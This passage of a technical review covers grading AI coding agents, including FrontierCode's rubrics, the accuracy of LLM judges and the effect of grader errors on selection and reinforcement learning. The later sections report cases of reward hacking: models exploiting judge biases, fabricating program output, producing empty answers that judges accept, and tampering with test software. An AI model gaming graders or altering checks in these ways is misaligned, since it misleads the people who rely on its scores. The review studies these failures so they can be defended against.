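Assessing readability, fit with the project's conventions, useful documentation and sound design takes judgement. Predefined checks can cover one part of a topic but not another. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026), they can verify a program's formatting but miss poorly chosen method names and misleading comments.

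One sensible policy is to use a model only for what programs can't check. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) does this for code that uses PETSc, a library for large scientific calculations. Six of the eight evaluators in its final stage use a model to judge qualities such as readability and whether the numerical method suits the problem.

A clean linter report is poor evidence of good design. *SWE-CI* (2026) compared models' working solutions with human ones. The models' code did better on the linter Pylint, which checks conventions such as naming and line length, but worse on a maintainability index, which penalises complicated branching. The index is also calculated mechanically, so it doesn't show whether a complicated function needed to be complicated.

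### How FrontierCode grades a patch

FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to turn a maintainer's standards into a rubric. Lu and colleagues worked with more than 20 open-source developers, who wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain. The developers spent over 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks, or more than 6,000 hours in total.

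The agent gets a short task description and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, because Lu and colleagues want the agent to work out what the maintainer would expect. The rubric for each task can use six grading methods:

| Method | What happens | The item passes if | Role of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | The grader runs the task author's tests on the patched code | All the tests pass | None |
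| Command | The grader runs a command, such as a build or linter | The command reports no error | None |
| Reverse-classical | The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code | The tests fail | None |
| Scope | The grader compares the changed files and lines with set limits | The patch is within the limits | Sometimes checks where in a file the changes are |
| Adaptive classical | A model fits the tests and the patch to each other, and the grader runs the tests | The adapted tests pass | Makes the adaptation |
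| Prompt | A model reads the patch against a written criterion | The model's score reaches a threshold | Gives the verdict |

The reverse-classical check shows that the agent's tests depend on the change, but not that they test the right thing. A test that calls a function introduced by the patch will fail on the old code whatever else it contains. The check also doesn't suit some kinds of work, such as performance fixes. These are supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so a good test should often pass on both the old and new code.

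The task author marks each item as a blocker or a non-blocker and gives it a weight. A blocker is something for which the maintainer would refuse to merge, such as a wrong result, a serious slowdown or a change to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style and readability that would not necessarily stop a merge. If $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $p_i$ is 1 when the patch satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the score is

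$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the patch fails any blocker} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Lu and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of patches that clear every blocker. Two models can have the same average score but different pass rates. A model that clears the blockers on half the tasks and satisfies every other item on those has an average score of 50%. So does a model that clears the blockers on every task but earns only half the weight each time. A maintainer would prefer the second model, since all its patches are mergeable.

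Scores also depend heavily on which tasks the average includes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. The last two figures imply a score of about 87% on the easiest 50, if the same reasoning setting was best for both sets.

### A scored example

One FrontierCode task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent has to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING()` that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error, the channel for diagnostic messages. The helper has to print even when the user has not asked for detailed output, and the agent should use it for every warning in the program.

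Some warnings run over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the helper for the first line and wrote the other lines straight to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, but if the project later changed the helper to write to a log file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. One blocker requires a single call for the whole message, so these patches score zero.

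To illustrate the scoring, suppose the rubric had the five items below. The weights and most of the items are invented.

| Item | Blocker | Weight | Patch A: one call per warning | Patch B: helper for the first line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings appear on standard error in every mode | Yes | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| The build and linter succeed | Yes | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Each multi-line warning uses a single call | Yes | 2 | Pass | Fail |
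| The new tests fail on the old code | No | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| The new code is easy to read | No | 1 | Fail | Pass |
| Score | | 10 | 90% | 0% |

Patch B satisfies items worth 8 of the 10 points but scores 0% because it fails the third item, which is a blocker. If the author had made that item a non-blocker, patch B would have scored 80%, close behind patch A, with the same marks on every item. The difference comes entirely from the author's opinion about what should stop a merge.

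That opinion seems defensible but not obvious. The instructions call for the helper "in every instance" of a warning message, and patch B arguably complies, because only the first line carries the prefix. Another maintainer might merge the patch and ask for a tidier version later.

### Tests that adapt to the solution

FrontierCode's adaptive grading is meant to stop narrow tests from rejecting correct patches. A tool called mutagent uses a model to edit the tests, or the program under test, until the two are compatible. The grader then runs the tests normally.

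In the pylint task described earlier, for example, a model could replace `get_annotation` in the tests with the name of the agent's own function, and the tests would then check what the patch does.

The drawback is that a model has to decide which differences are superficial. A different function name usually is. But suppose the original test expects an error for invalid input, and the agent's function returns an empty list. If the model rewrites the test to expect an empty list, a patch that may be wrong will pass. If the model edits the program instead, it may accidentally fix a bug, and the agent will get credit for the fix.

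Running the adapted tests is still an objective check, but choosing how to adapt them involves judgment. Two correct solutions may get different tests, as they do in Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench, and the same patch could get different tests on two grading runs. A benchmark's builders can reduce the risk by letting the model change names and imports but not expected results, and by running the adapted tests on a solution they know to be wrong to make sure it still fails. With these limits, adapting tests is probably worth the loss of objectivity for open-ended tasks, because narrow tests reject many correct patches.

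### Quality control

It is fairly simple to improve a test suite that makes mistakes. Someone looks at the solutions it marked wrongly and fixes the tests. Rubrics are harder, as Lu and colleagues explain, because two working solutions can deserve different scores, so the rubric also has to put them in the right order. Each FrontierCode task goes through these steps:

1. The author reviews every rubric item and writes down the reason for it.
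2. The author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. Cognition's agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat. If an attempt succeeds, the rubric is too lenient.
3. The author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid.
4. The author writes four more solutions of varying quality, meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. This checks that the rubric can tell mediocre work from good work.
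5. An experienced contributor reviews the task over several rounds, and then a Cognition researcher does a final review. For a random sample of tasks, researchers also solve the task themselves. Any reviewer can send a task back.

Steps 2 and 3 directly test for false acceptances and false rejections, which the makers of SWE-bench did not do when they reused the tests from merged pull requests. Step 4 is the weak point because the person who wrote the rubric also writes the calibration solutions and decides what each should score. The step therefore checks that the rubric reproduces that person's opinion, but can't show that another maintainer of the same project would agree. Such disagreement could be considerable, since METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had merged. The announcement reports no comparison between FrontierCode's scores and the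 decisions of maintainers who had not written the rubrics.

### The 81% improvement

Lu and colleagues describe the benefit of this work in two ways. In the summary of their announcement, they report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, meaning fewer false acceptances. Later they report 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", a measure that would also include false rejections.

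In Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, false acceptances made up 8.5% of all trials and false rejections 24%, a total of 32.5%. Cutting only the false acceptances by 81% would lower the total to 25.6%, while cutting all the errors by 81% would lower it to 6.2%. Under either reading, the 81% figure also depends on who decided which solutions were correct, and the announcement says only that it comes from an analysis of agents' runs.

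Cognition, which sells Devin, has a commercial interest in the results. In September it used FrontierCode to promote its own coding model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% on the 100 hardest tasks, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 64% lower cost. Cognition has a good reason to keep the tasks private, which is to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing the rubrics as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified.

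### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

Since version 1.1, a FrontierCode run scores zero if it is flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution, though agents may use the internet (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) made much larger changes. The tasks come from 55% more projects and include security patches and performance work. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. There are 43% more blocking criteria, and many of the criteria now test what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

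Rubric items for thoroughness come close to testing unstated behaviour, one of the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. The difference is whether a competent programmer could have worked out the requirement. Somebody who fixes a bug and sees the same mistake in the next function has good reason to fix it there too. In the SymPy task that OpenAI criticised, nothing in the description pointed to the two extra problems that the tests covered. Many cases will fall between these two, and their scores will depend on what the rubric's author considers obvious.

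In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition explains that its reviews often found cases the original fixes had missed. In one task, an automated audit found a security vulnerability in the merged code. Some of the original human fixes would therefore probably fail the benchmark, which means "mergeable" here can be a stricter standard than the one maintainers apply in practice.

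Scores fell for every model that Cognition listed on both versions, though by very different amounts:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models listed, probably because the new tasks are harder for models of this class. Tuning to the older benchmark is a less likely explanation, because SWE-2 led Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to build it, by about 6 points on both versions. Cognition made the rubrics stricter and the tasks larger at the same time, so these scores don't show how much each change contributed to the fall.

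### How well models mark single items

FrontierCode relies on a model to mark some of its items, so its scores depend on how accurately the model marks them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested how often models mark an item correctly. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, and in each one a judge decides whether a piece of work satisfies a single rubric item. In 1,615 cases the work is a research report, averaging about 7,000 tokens. In the other 843 it is the full record of a coding agent's run, averaging about 49,000 tokens.

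Two groups of people separately labelled every case. They agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81) and settled the rest by looking at the evidence again. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied items and its accuracy on unsatisfied items, so random guessing would average 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
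| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| People, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges did about as well as one person. The comparison slightly favours the people, because their own labels contributed to the final labels. A stronger model helps much more with coding runs than with reports, because the evidence in a coding run may be spread over dozens of commands and edits. The small Qwen3.5-9B was 7 points behind the best judge on reports and 18 points behind on coding runs. The judges all date from May 2026 or earlier, so current models probably do better.

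Judges made two main kinds of mistake. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence as enough. In an example based on a real case, an agent had hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys and not to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused and cited the rule. The rubric item required the agent to avoid quoting its hidden instructions, and the judge marked it as met because the agent had kept the key secret. At other times judges added requirements that were not in the item, as Mahmud's judges did with circuit designs.

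The leading judges also differed in strictness, and how strict each was depended on the task. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook a missing step. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict. The three judges' errors on coding runs overlapped by only 21% on average. If overlap means the items both judges in a pair got wrong as a share of those either got wrong, independent errors would overlap by about 7%. The judges' mistakes are still related, but apparently less so than those of Kohli's nine judges, so a mixed panel may help more with this kind of marking.

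### Wording, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues tried several ways of running the judge, using six models and a fifth of the cases. That leaves only about 170 coding items, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

The prompt's wording affected judges' scores, but not in a predictable direction. Telling the judge to require that a rubric item be explicitly and completely satisfied raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding runs by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six on these tasks, so there is at least one large exception. Teams should test a prompt on the judge they plan to use.

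A judge that marks several items in one call reads the work only once, rather than once per item. This made little difference to accuracy on research reports, but on coding runs every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by more than 10 points. A judge that marks a whole rubric at once may therefore be much less accurate than its results on single items suggest.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped, particularly on coding runs, but nearly all the gain came from the first three to five votes. Mahmud found no gain on circuit modules, where judges mostly repeated their mistakes. Mistakes that vary between attempts seem to be more common when the judge has to search a long record.

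The judge's remaining errors do more harm when the item is a blocker. If the judge wrongly fails 10% of satisfied items, a weighted average falls moderately, and by about the same amount for every model being graded. But if the judge marks three blockers and its errors are independent, a patch that deserves to pass gets zero with probability $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%. The repeated votes are therefore most useful on blockers, and a program should check a blocker instead of a model wherever it can.

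### Narrow questions and broad ones

The type of question also matters. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, studied whether coding agents do things that nobody asked for, such as changing unrelated files. A program checked most of this by comparing files before and after the run. For four questions they used a judge that read the agent's log:

- Did the agent read the files it needed, and no others?
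- Did it change its computing environment unnecessarily, for example by installing packages?
- Did it waste resources, for example by repeating a command that kept failing?
- Did it do what the user asked?

Three people labelled 200 runs on each question, and their majority label was the reference verdict. The table shows how often three judges agreed with it.

| Judge | Files read | Environment | Resources | Instructions followed |
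|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 92.5% | 93.5% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0% | 74.0% | 48.0% | 70.5% |

The judges did worst at deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions. Do and colleagues say this is because the judge must follow every action through a long log and work out whether the combined result meets the request. For the question about files, the judge only had to compare the log with a list of required files it had been given.

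Some of the high agreement figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because violations were rare. In the main experiments, Gemini 3 Flash flagged about 8% of runs for changes to the environment and 6% for wasted resources, averaged over the agents tested. If the 200 labelled runs were similar, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people about 92% of the time on the first question and 94% on the second. Gemini 3 Flash did no better, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The 96.5% for files is much stronger evidence, because the judge flagged about half of the runs on that question. On instructions it flagged about 40%, and if people did the same, 72% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.4.

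### Readability and other matters of taste

Neither study tested the items for which code review most needs a reader. RuVerBench left out items that depend on subjective preference because people could not label them reproducibly. The four questions in Do and colleagues' study all concern what an agent did.

There is less evidence on subjective items, and the results are worse. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites a benchmark on which models' readability scores for Java code had a correlation of 0.25 with people's ratings. An older program that calculates readability from features of the text had a correlation of 0.31. For Python, the models' correlation was near zero (0.02). The low correlations may be partly due to the ratings themselves, because people disagree about what is readable and no judge can match conflicting ratings.

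These results are a reason to distrust any rubric in which a model scores "readability" or "maintainability" without being told what to look for. They don't show that FrontierCode's quality items are unreliable, since a question such as whether a multi-line warning uses a single call is far more specific than a request to rate readability.

### When splitting a judgement into items helps

Splitting a judgement into rubric items works best when each item has an answer that someone can find in the patch. Two maintainers might disagree about whether to merge the `LOG_WARNING` patch, but they would agree about whether it uses one call or three. A model can mark that item, a person can check the mark, and the agent's developers can see why the patch lost points. Pombal and colleagues also found that a judge favours its own model's work less when the items are specific.

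Splitting a question into rubric items helps much less when the items are as vague as the question. Mittal and colleagues compared chat answers on several criteria, one of which runs from "generic and conventional" to "in-depth, creative domain-aware solutions". Their example of the better end stores keys in a B-tree, a structure for searching large collections, and their example of the other end stores them in a list. But a list is the better choice for twenty keys. A judge marking this item still has to decide what suits the project, which is the judgement the rubric was supposed to break up.

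Even a rubric made of clear items can move the judgement to an earlier stage, when its author decides what to include and how much each item counts. If a rubric has three items on documentation and one on design, all equally weighted, documentation counts three times as much as design, even if nobody intended that. The author also has to foresee what could go wrong, because a patch that adds an unnecessary dependency loses no points if no item covers dependencies. A catch-all item for any other reason not to merge would close that gap, but it would again rely on the judge's overall opinion.

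Moving the judgement to the maintainer can still be an improvement, because the maintainer makes it once, in writing, before seeing any agent's work, and it then applies equally to every patch. But the score reflects the maintainer's preferences, however accurately the judge marks the items.

A team can test how much those preferences matter by scoring the same patches again with equal weights, and with each debatable blocker turned into a non-blocker. If the ranking of the models changes, it partly reflects one maintainer's taste, and the team should ask other maintainers of the project which of the patches they would merge. It also helps to publish the program-checked and model-marked parts of the score separately, so that readers can tell whether a low total comes from code that fails a check or from code that the judge marked down. The PETSc framework keeps its category scores for this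 reason.

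## What happens when a grader is used to select or train models

Developers often use a grader to keep the attempt it scores highest out of several an agent makes at a task, or to train a model to earn better grades. An error rate measured on ordinary attempts can then be misleading, because selection and training both favour any answer the grader accepts, including wrong ones.

### Keeping the first accepted attempt

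Suppose an agent keeps trying until the grader accepts something. Each attempt is right with probability $x$, and the grader has a false acceptance rate $a$ and a false rejection rate $r$. If its errors are independent from one attempt to the next, the chance that the kept answer is right is

$$\frac{(1-r)\,x}{(1-r)\,x + a\,(1-x)}$$

The formula does not include the number of attempts because a rejection leaves the odds for the next attempt unchanged. An accepted tenth attempt is therefore as likely to be right as an accepted first one. Extra attempts only raise the chance that the grader accepts something, which is $1-(1-y)^n$ after $n$ attempts, where $y$ is the share of attempts the grader accepts.

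Take a grader that errs 10% of the time in each direction and an agent that is right 30% of the time:

| Attempts allowed | Keeps a right answer | Keeps a wrong answer | Accepts nothing | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 66% | 79% |
| 5 | 69% | 18% | 13% | 79% |
| 10 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 79% |
| No limit | 79% | 21% | 0% | 79% |

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes extra attempts less useful. Suppose the agent is right 30% of the time on half the tasks and 5% of the time on the rest. With one attempt per task, 66% of the accepted answers are right. With unlimited attempts, only 56% are, because the later attempts mostly add answers to the hard tasks, where two in three accepted answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit in this example is six attempts per task, even ignoring the compute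 used by extra attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They drew at least 200 solutions per HumanEval problem from each of several models, selected solutions with the original tests, and checked the results with a much larger set of tests. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many solutions were drawn. With a penalty for wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

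### The grader's error rate depends on who wrote the work

The formula also assumes that the false acceptance rate stays the same when the agent changes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured this rate for HumanEval's original tests on programs from 17 models. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weak models produce more false acceptances. They counted wrong programs as a share of those that passed, while Iyengar's rates are shares of all wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. At the rates above, and with no false rejections, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but each one is more likely to pass the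 tests. A team that switches to a better agent should therefore measure its grader again.

Many systems keep the highest-scoring attempt instead of the first accepted one. As the number of attempts grows, the result depends less on the grader's average accuracy and more on how often its highest scores are right. Iyengar tested a score that combined many judges and reward models (models trained to score answers). Choosing answers by this score got 86% to 93% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500 right, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected each answer. On the hard science questions in GPQA, it got about 43% right, which was worse than asking one judge once.

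Adding judges gave mixed results as well. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine did not help, because it raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by only 3%. On GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the share of tasks answered correctly rose by up to 4.8 points.

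A judge used to filter attempts should be stricter when there are more attempts to choose from. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt through a judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. A lenient filter worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

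### Random errors in training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and making the kinds of attempts that earn a reward more likely. If a grader supplies the reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then an attempt whose true reward is $x$ earns on average

$$a + (1 - a - r)\,x$$

This is the earlier formula for an agent's score, rearranged. With the 10% grader, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for a group of attempts at the same task. This comparison cancels the constant $a$ but leaves the factor $1 - a - r$ (here 0.8).

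Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this factor affects training. If it is positive, the model still learns, but more slowly. If it is zero, the model learns nothing. If it is negative, the model gets worse, because wrong answers receive more reward than right ones. Their experiments on Python problems showed the same three outcomes.

In practice a training run has a limited budget, so slower learning can mean a worse model at the end. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports scores from Rad and colleagues' experiments. The model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With the factor at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, so the damage also depends on the type of error.

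Moderate rates of random grading errors sometimes do little harm to training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and randomly reversed test results. When they reversed the results for a whole group of attempts at once, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% reached without noise at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40% it dropped substantially. Each setting had only a few runs, so the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points. Reversing results for individual attempts did more harm, lowering the best score from 90.0% to 86.4% at a noise rate of 10%.

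Some models tolerate incorrect rewards better than others. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2025 study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with flipped rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at a rate of 30%.

Qwen models may also make noisy rewards look better than they are. In one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. One possible explanation is that the model had already seen the problems. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

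### Errors that follow a pattern

Random grading errors average out over many attempts, but a grader that consistently overrates answers with a certain feature rewards the model for producing that feature.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems with known answers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. False rejections that followed a pattern also mostly delayed it, because the model learned to avoid whatever caused them. For example, when the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

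False acceptances that followed a pattern were much worse. In one test, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and still tried to solve the problem, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write Python code and then make up its output, which got in the way of the right answer.

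A grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict how much it harmed the model. Egashira and colleagues also tried a grader that accepted answers close to the right one, then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction. The new grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced a worse model, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

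Using a correct grader on every tenth training step prevented most of the levelling-off, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

Real test suites also make the same mistakes every time, since a wrong program that passes once will always pass. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the harm by training the same small model twice on 250 Python tasks, once with rewards from the original tests (about three per task) and once with rewards from about 105 extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the model trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely.

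Zhang checked all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs and confirmed that 48% had real bugs. The rest failed the extra tests but were not clearly wrong. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. The result probably differs from the "python" experiment because each gap in these tests helps with only one task, so the model had no general habit to learn. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models or longer training might still learn one.

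### Training against a judge

A judge applies the same biases to every task, so a model that learns to exploit them can gain reward on all tasks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) marked each answer against a rubric, and three leading models re-marked the answers.

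At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the rubric items for which the model had just begun to earn credit, and counted an item as wrongly credited if all three leading models rejected it. The wrongly credited share of these medical items rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Before training, the weak judge had wrongly credited about 10% of all medical items, which did little to predict the later increase.

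The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training. But the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

A stronger judge does not make up for gaps in a rubric. Even with the strong judge, leading models preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric but the untrained model's answers when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubric mostly rewarded completeness.

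A judge that selects well may still be unsafe for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two model graders that were nearly equal at picking the best of several coding attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. Selection works if the top-scoring attempt is correct, but training uses every score. The grader that failed was worse at separating correct attempts from incorrect ones across the whole range, and its scores were about three times further from the true success rates.

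Regularly grading the model's answers with a second, stronger judge can reveal exploitation early. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a judge from another family and tracks the gap between the two scores. If the training judge were always too generous by the same amount, the gap would stay constant, so a growing gap suggests that the model is learning that judge's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, with training increasingly pushing the model toward answers the bias favors. According to Gupta and Joshi, its experiments planted eight biases in judges, and models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. The second judge can be fooled too, so people should still read some of the answers.

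### How often tests and judges can be exploited

Gupta and Joshi collect rates from studies that looked for exploitable errors on purpose:

| Grader | What the study measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified's tests | Sampled tasks where a search found a wrong patch that passes | 28.5% |
| Scripted checks on agents that use tools | Exploit rates of 13 leading models | 0% to 22.3% |
| Llama-3-70B as judge | Responses with no real content that it accepted | 80.6% |
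| GPT-4o as judge | The same | 14.6% |
| OpenAI's o1 as judge | The same | 6.0% |

The first figure, from *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), counts tasks with at least one exploitable gap, not the share of wrong patches that pass, so it can't be compared directly with the judges' figures. The judges are also old, and newer ones may be harder to exploit.

In one study that used an LLM judge as the reward for training on mathematics problems, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Retraining the judge on the inputs that had fooled it prevented the collapses, but a new search found other inputs that fooled the retrained judge on 9% to 31% of attempts.

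Tests become just as vulnerable if the model can change the software that runs them, because one trick then works on every task. In one experiment where models could do this, two of eight learned to cheat. An easy defence is to keep the grading software out of the agent's reach, as the fresh containers described earlier do. For the scripted checks in the table, stronger protections cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success on the tasks.

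### Selecting with tests and a model together

Tests and judges make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. *R2E-Gym* (2025) demonstrated this early on with a coding agent that made 26 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. The agent solved 34.4% of tasks with one attempt, and at least one of the 26 was right on 64.4%. Using model-written tests to select an attempt solved 43.7%, and using a model that read the attempts solved 42.8%. Combining the two methods solved 51.0%, a little over half of the possible gain over a single attempt.

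The two selectors failed for different reasons. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the written tests distinguished the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones, so many patches tied. The model could break ties, but it relied heavily on the agent's commentary. Its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when it was given only the patch, and on one incorrect attempt its attention was highest on passages where the agent said it had succeeded.

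The combined method works in steps:

1. The model scores every attempt, and only the highest-scoring ones go on.
2. The project's existing tests remove patches that break something.
3. Each remaining patch gets a point for every new test it passes.
4. The model's score breaks ties.

Existing tests alone brought the combination to 47.4%, and the new tests added the other 3.6 points.

Later work keeps this general design. *LatentSift* (2026) describes the same sequence of model scores, existing tests and model-written tests, and tries to use fewer tokens. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* (ICLR 2026) found that writing tests and predicting correctness both do worse on harder problems, and that combining them consistently works better than either alone.

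Models have also become better at choosing among attempts on their own. Shum and colleagues' grader raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's score on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6% by choosing among 32 attempts. In *FunDM* (2026), a judge choosing among existing coding runs picked a passing run on 74 of 100 tasks, though every task had at least one. A random choice would have picked a passing run on about 55.

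Combining tests with a grading model's score also helps in training. In work by Shum and colleagues, using both gave 3 more points on SWE-bench Verified than using tests alone. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, and there are none if every attempt fails the tests. A grading model can still score an attempt that nearly worked above one that was far off.

Judges and tests can also filter the examples used for ordinary training. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that the two methods kept partly different sets of solutions, but models trained on either set performed about equally well.

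### Tests written by models

A hybrid grader often needs new tests because the project's existing ones don't cover the change. In the audit that found gaps in SWE-bench Verified, models wrote tests to close those gaps, but 61.9% of these repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution. A benchmark's builders can find and discard such tests by running them on the reference solution, but an agent choosing among its own patches doesn't have one.

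Model-written tests also tend to check for the mistakes that models make. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that test suites written by models often missed bugs in code written by people. People's errors were more varied than models' errors, which were similar to each other. Model-written tests may therefore be adequate for comparing agents but inadequate for protecting a project where both people and agents write code.

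Writing more tests can be a better use of effort than making more coding attempts. In *R2E-Gym*, going from 16 to 21 coding attempts raised the combined selector's result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five rounds of test writing instead raised it to 49.3%.

A rubric can sometimes select better patches than agent-written tests can. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent explored the project and wrote a rubric for the task, which a judge then used to choose among 16 patches. This solved 40.6% of tasks for one coding model and 54.2% for another, compared with 33.6% and 49.0% with agent-written tests. Fixed hidden tests were used to check which patches were correct, so the advantage doesn't come from counting good style as success.

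### Predicting test results when the code cannot run

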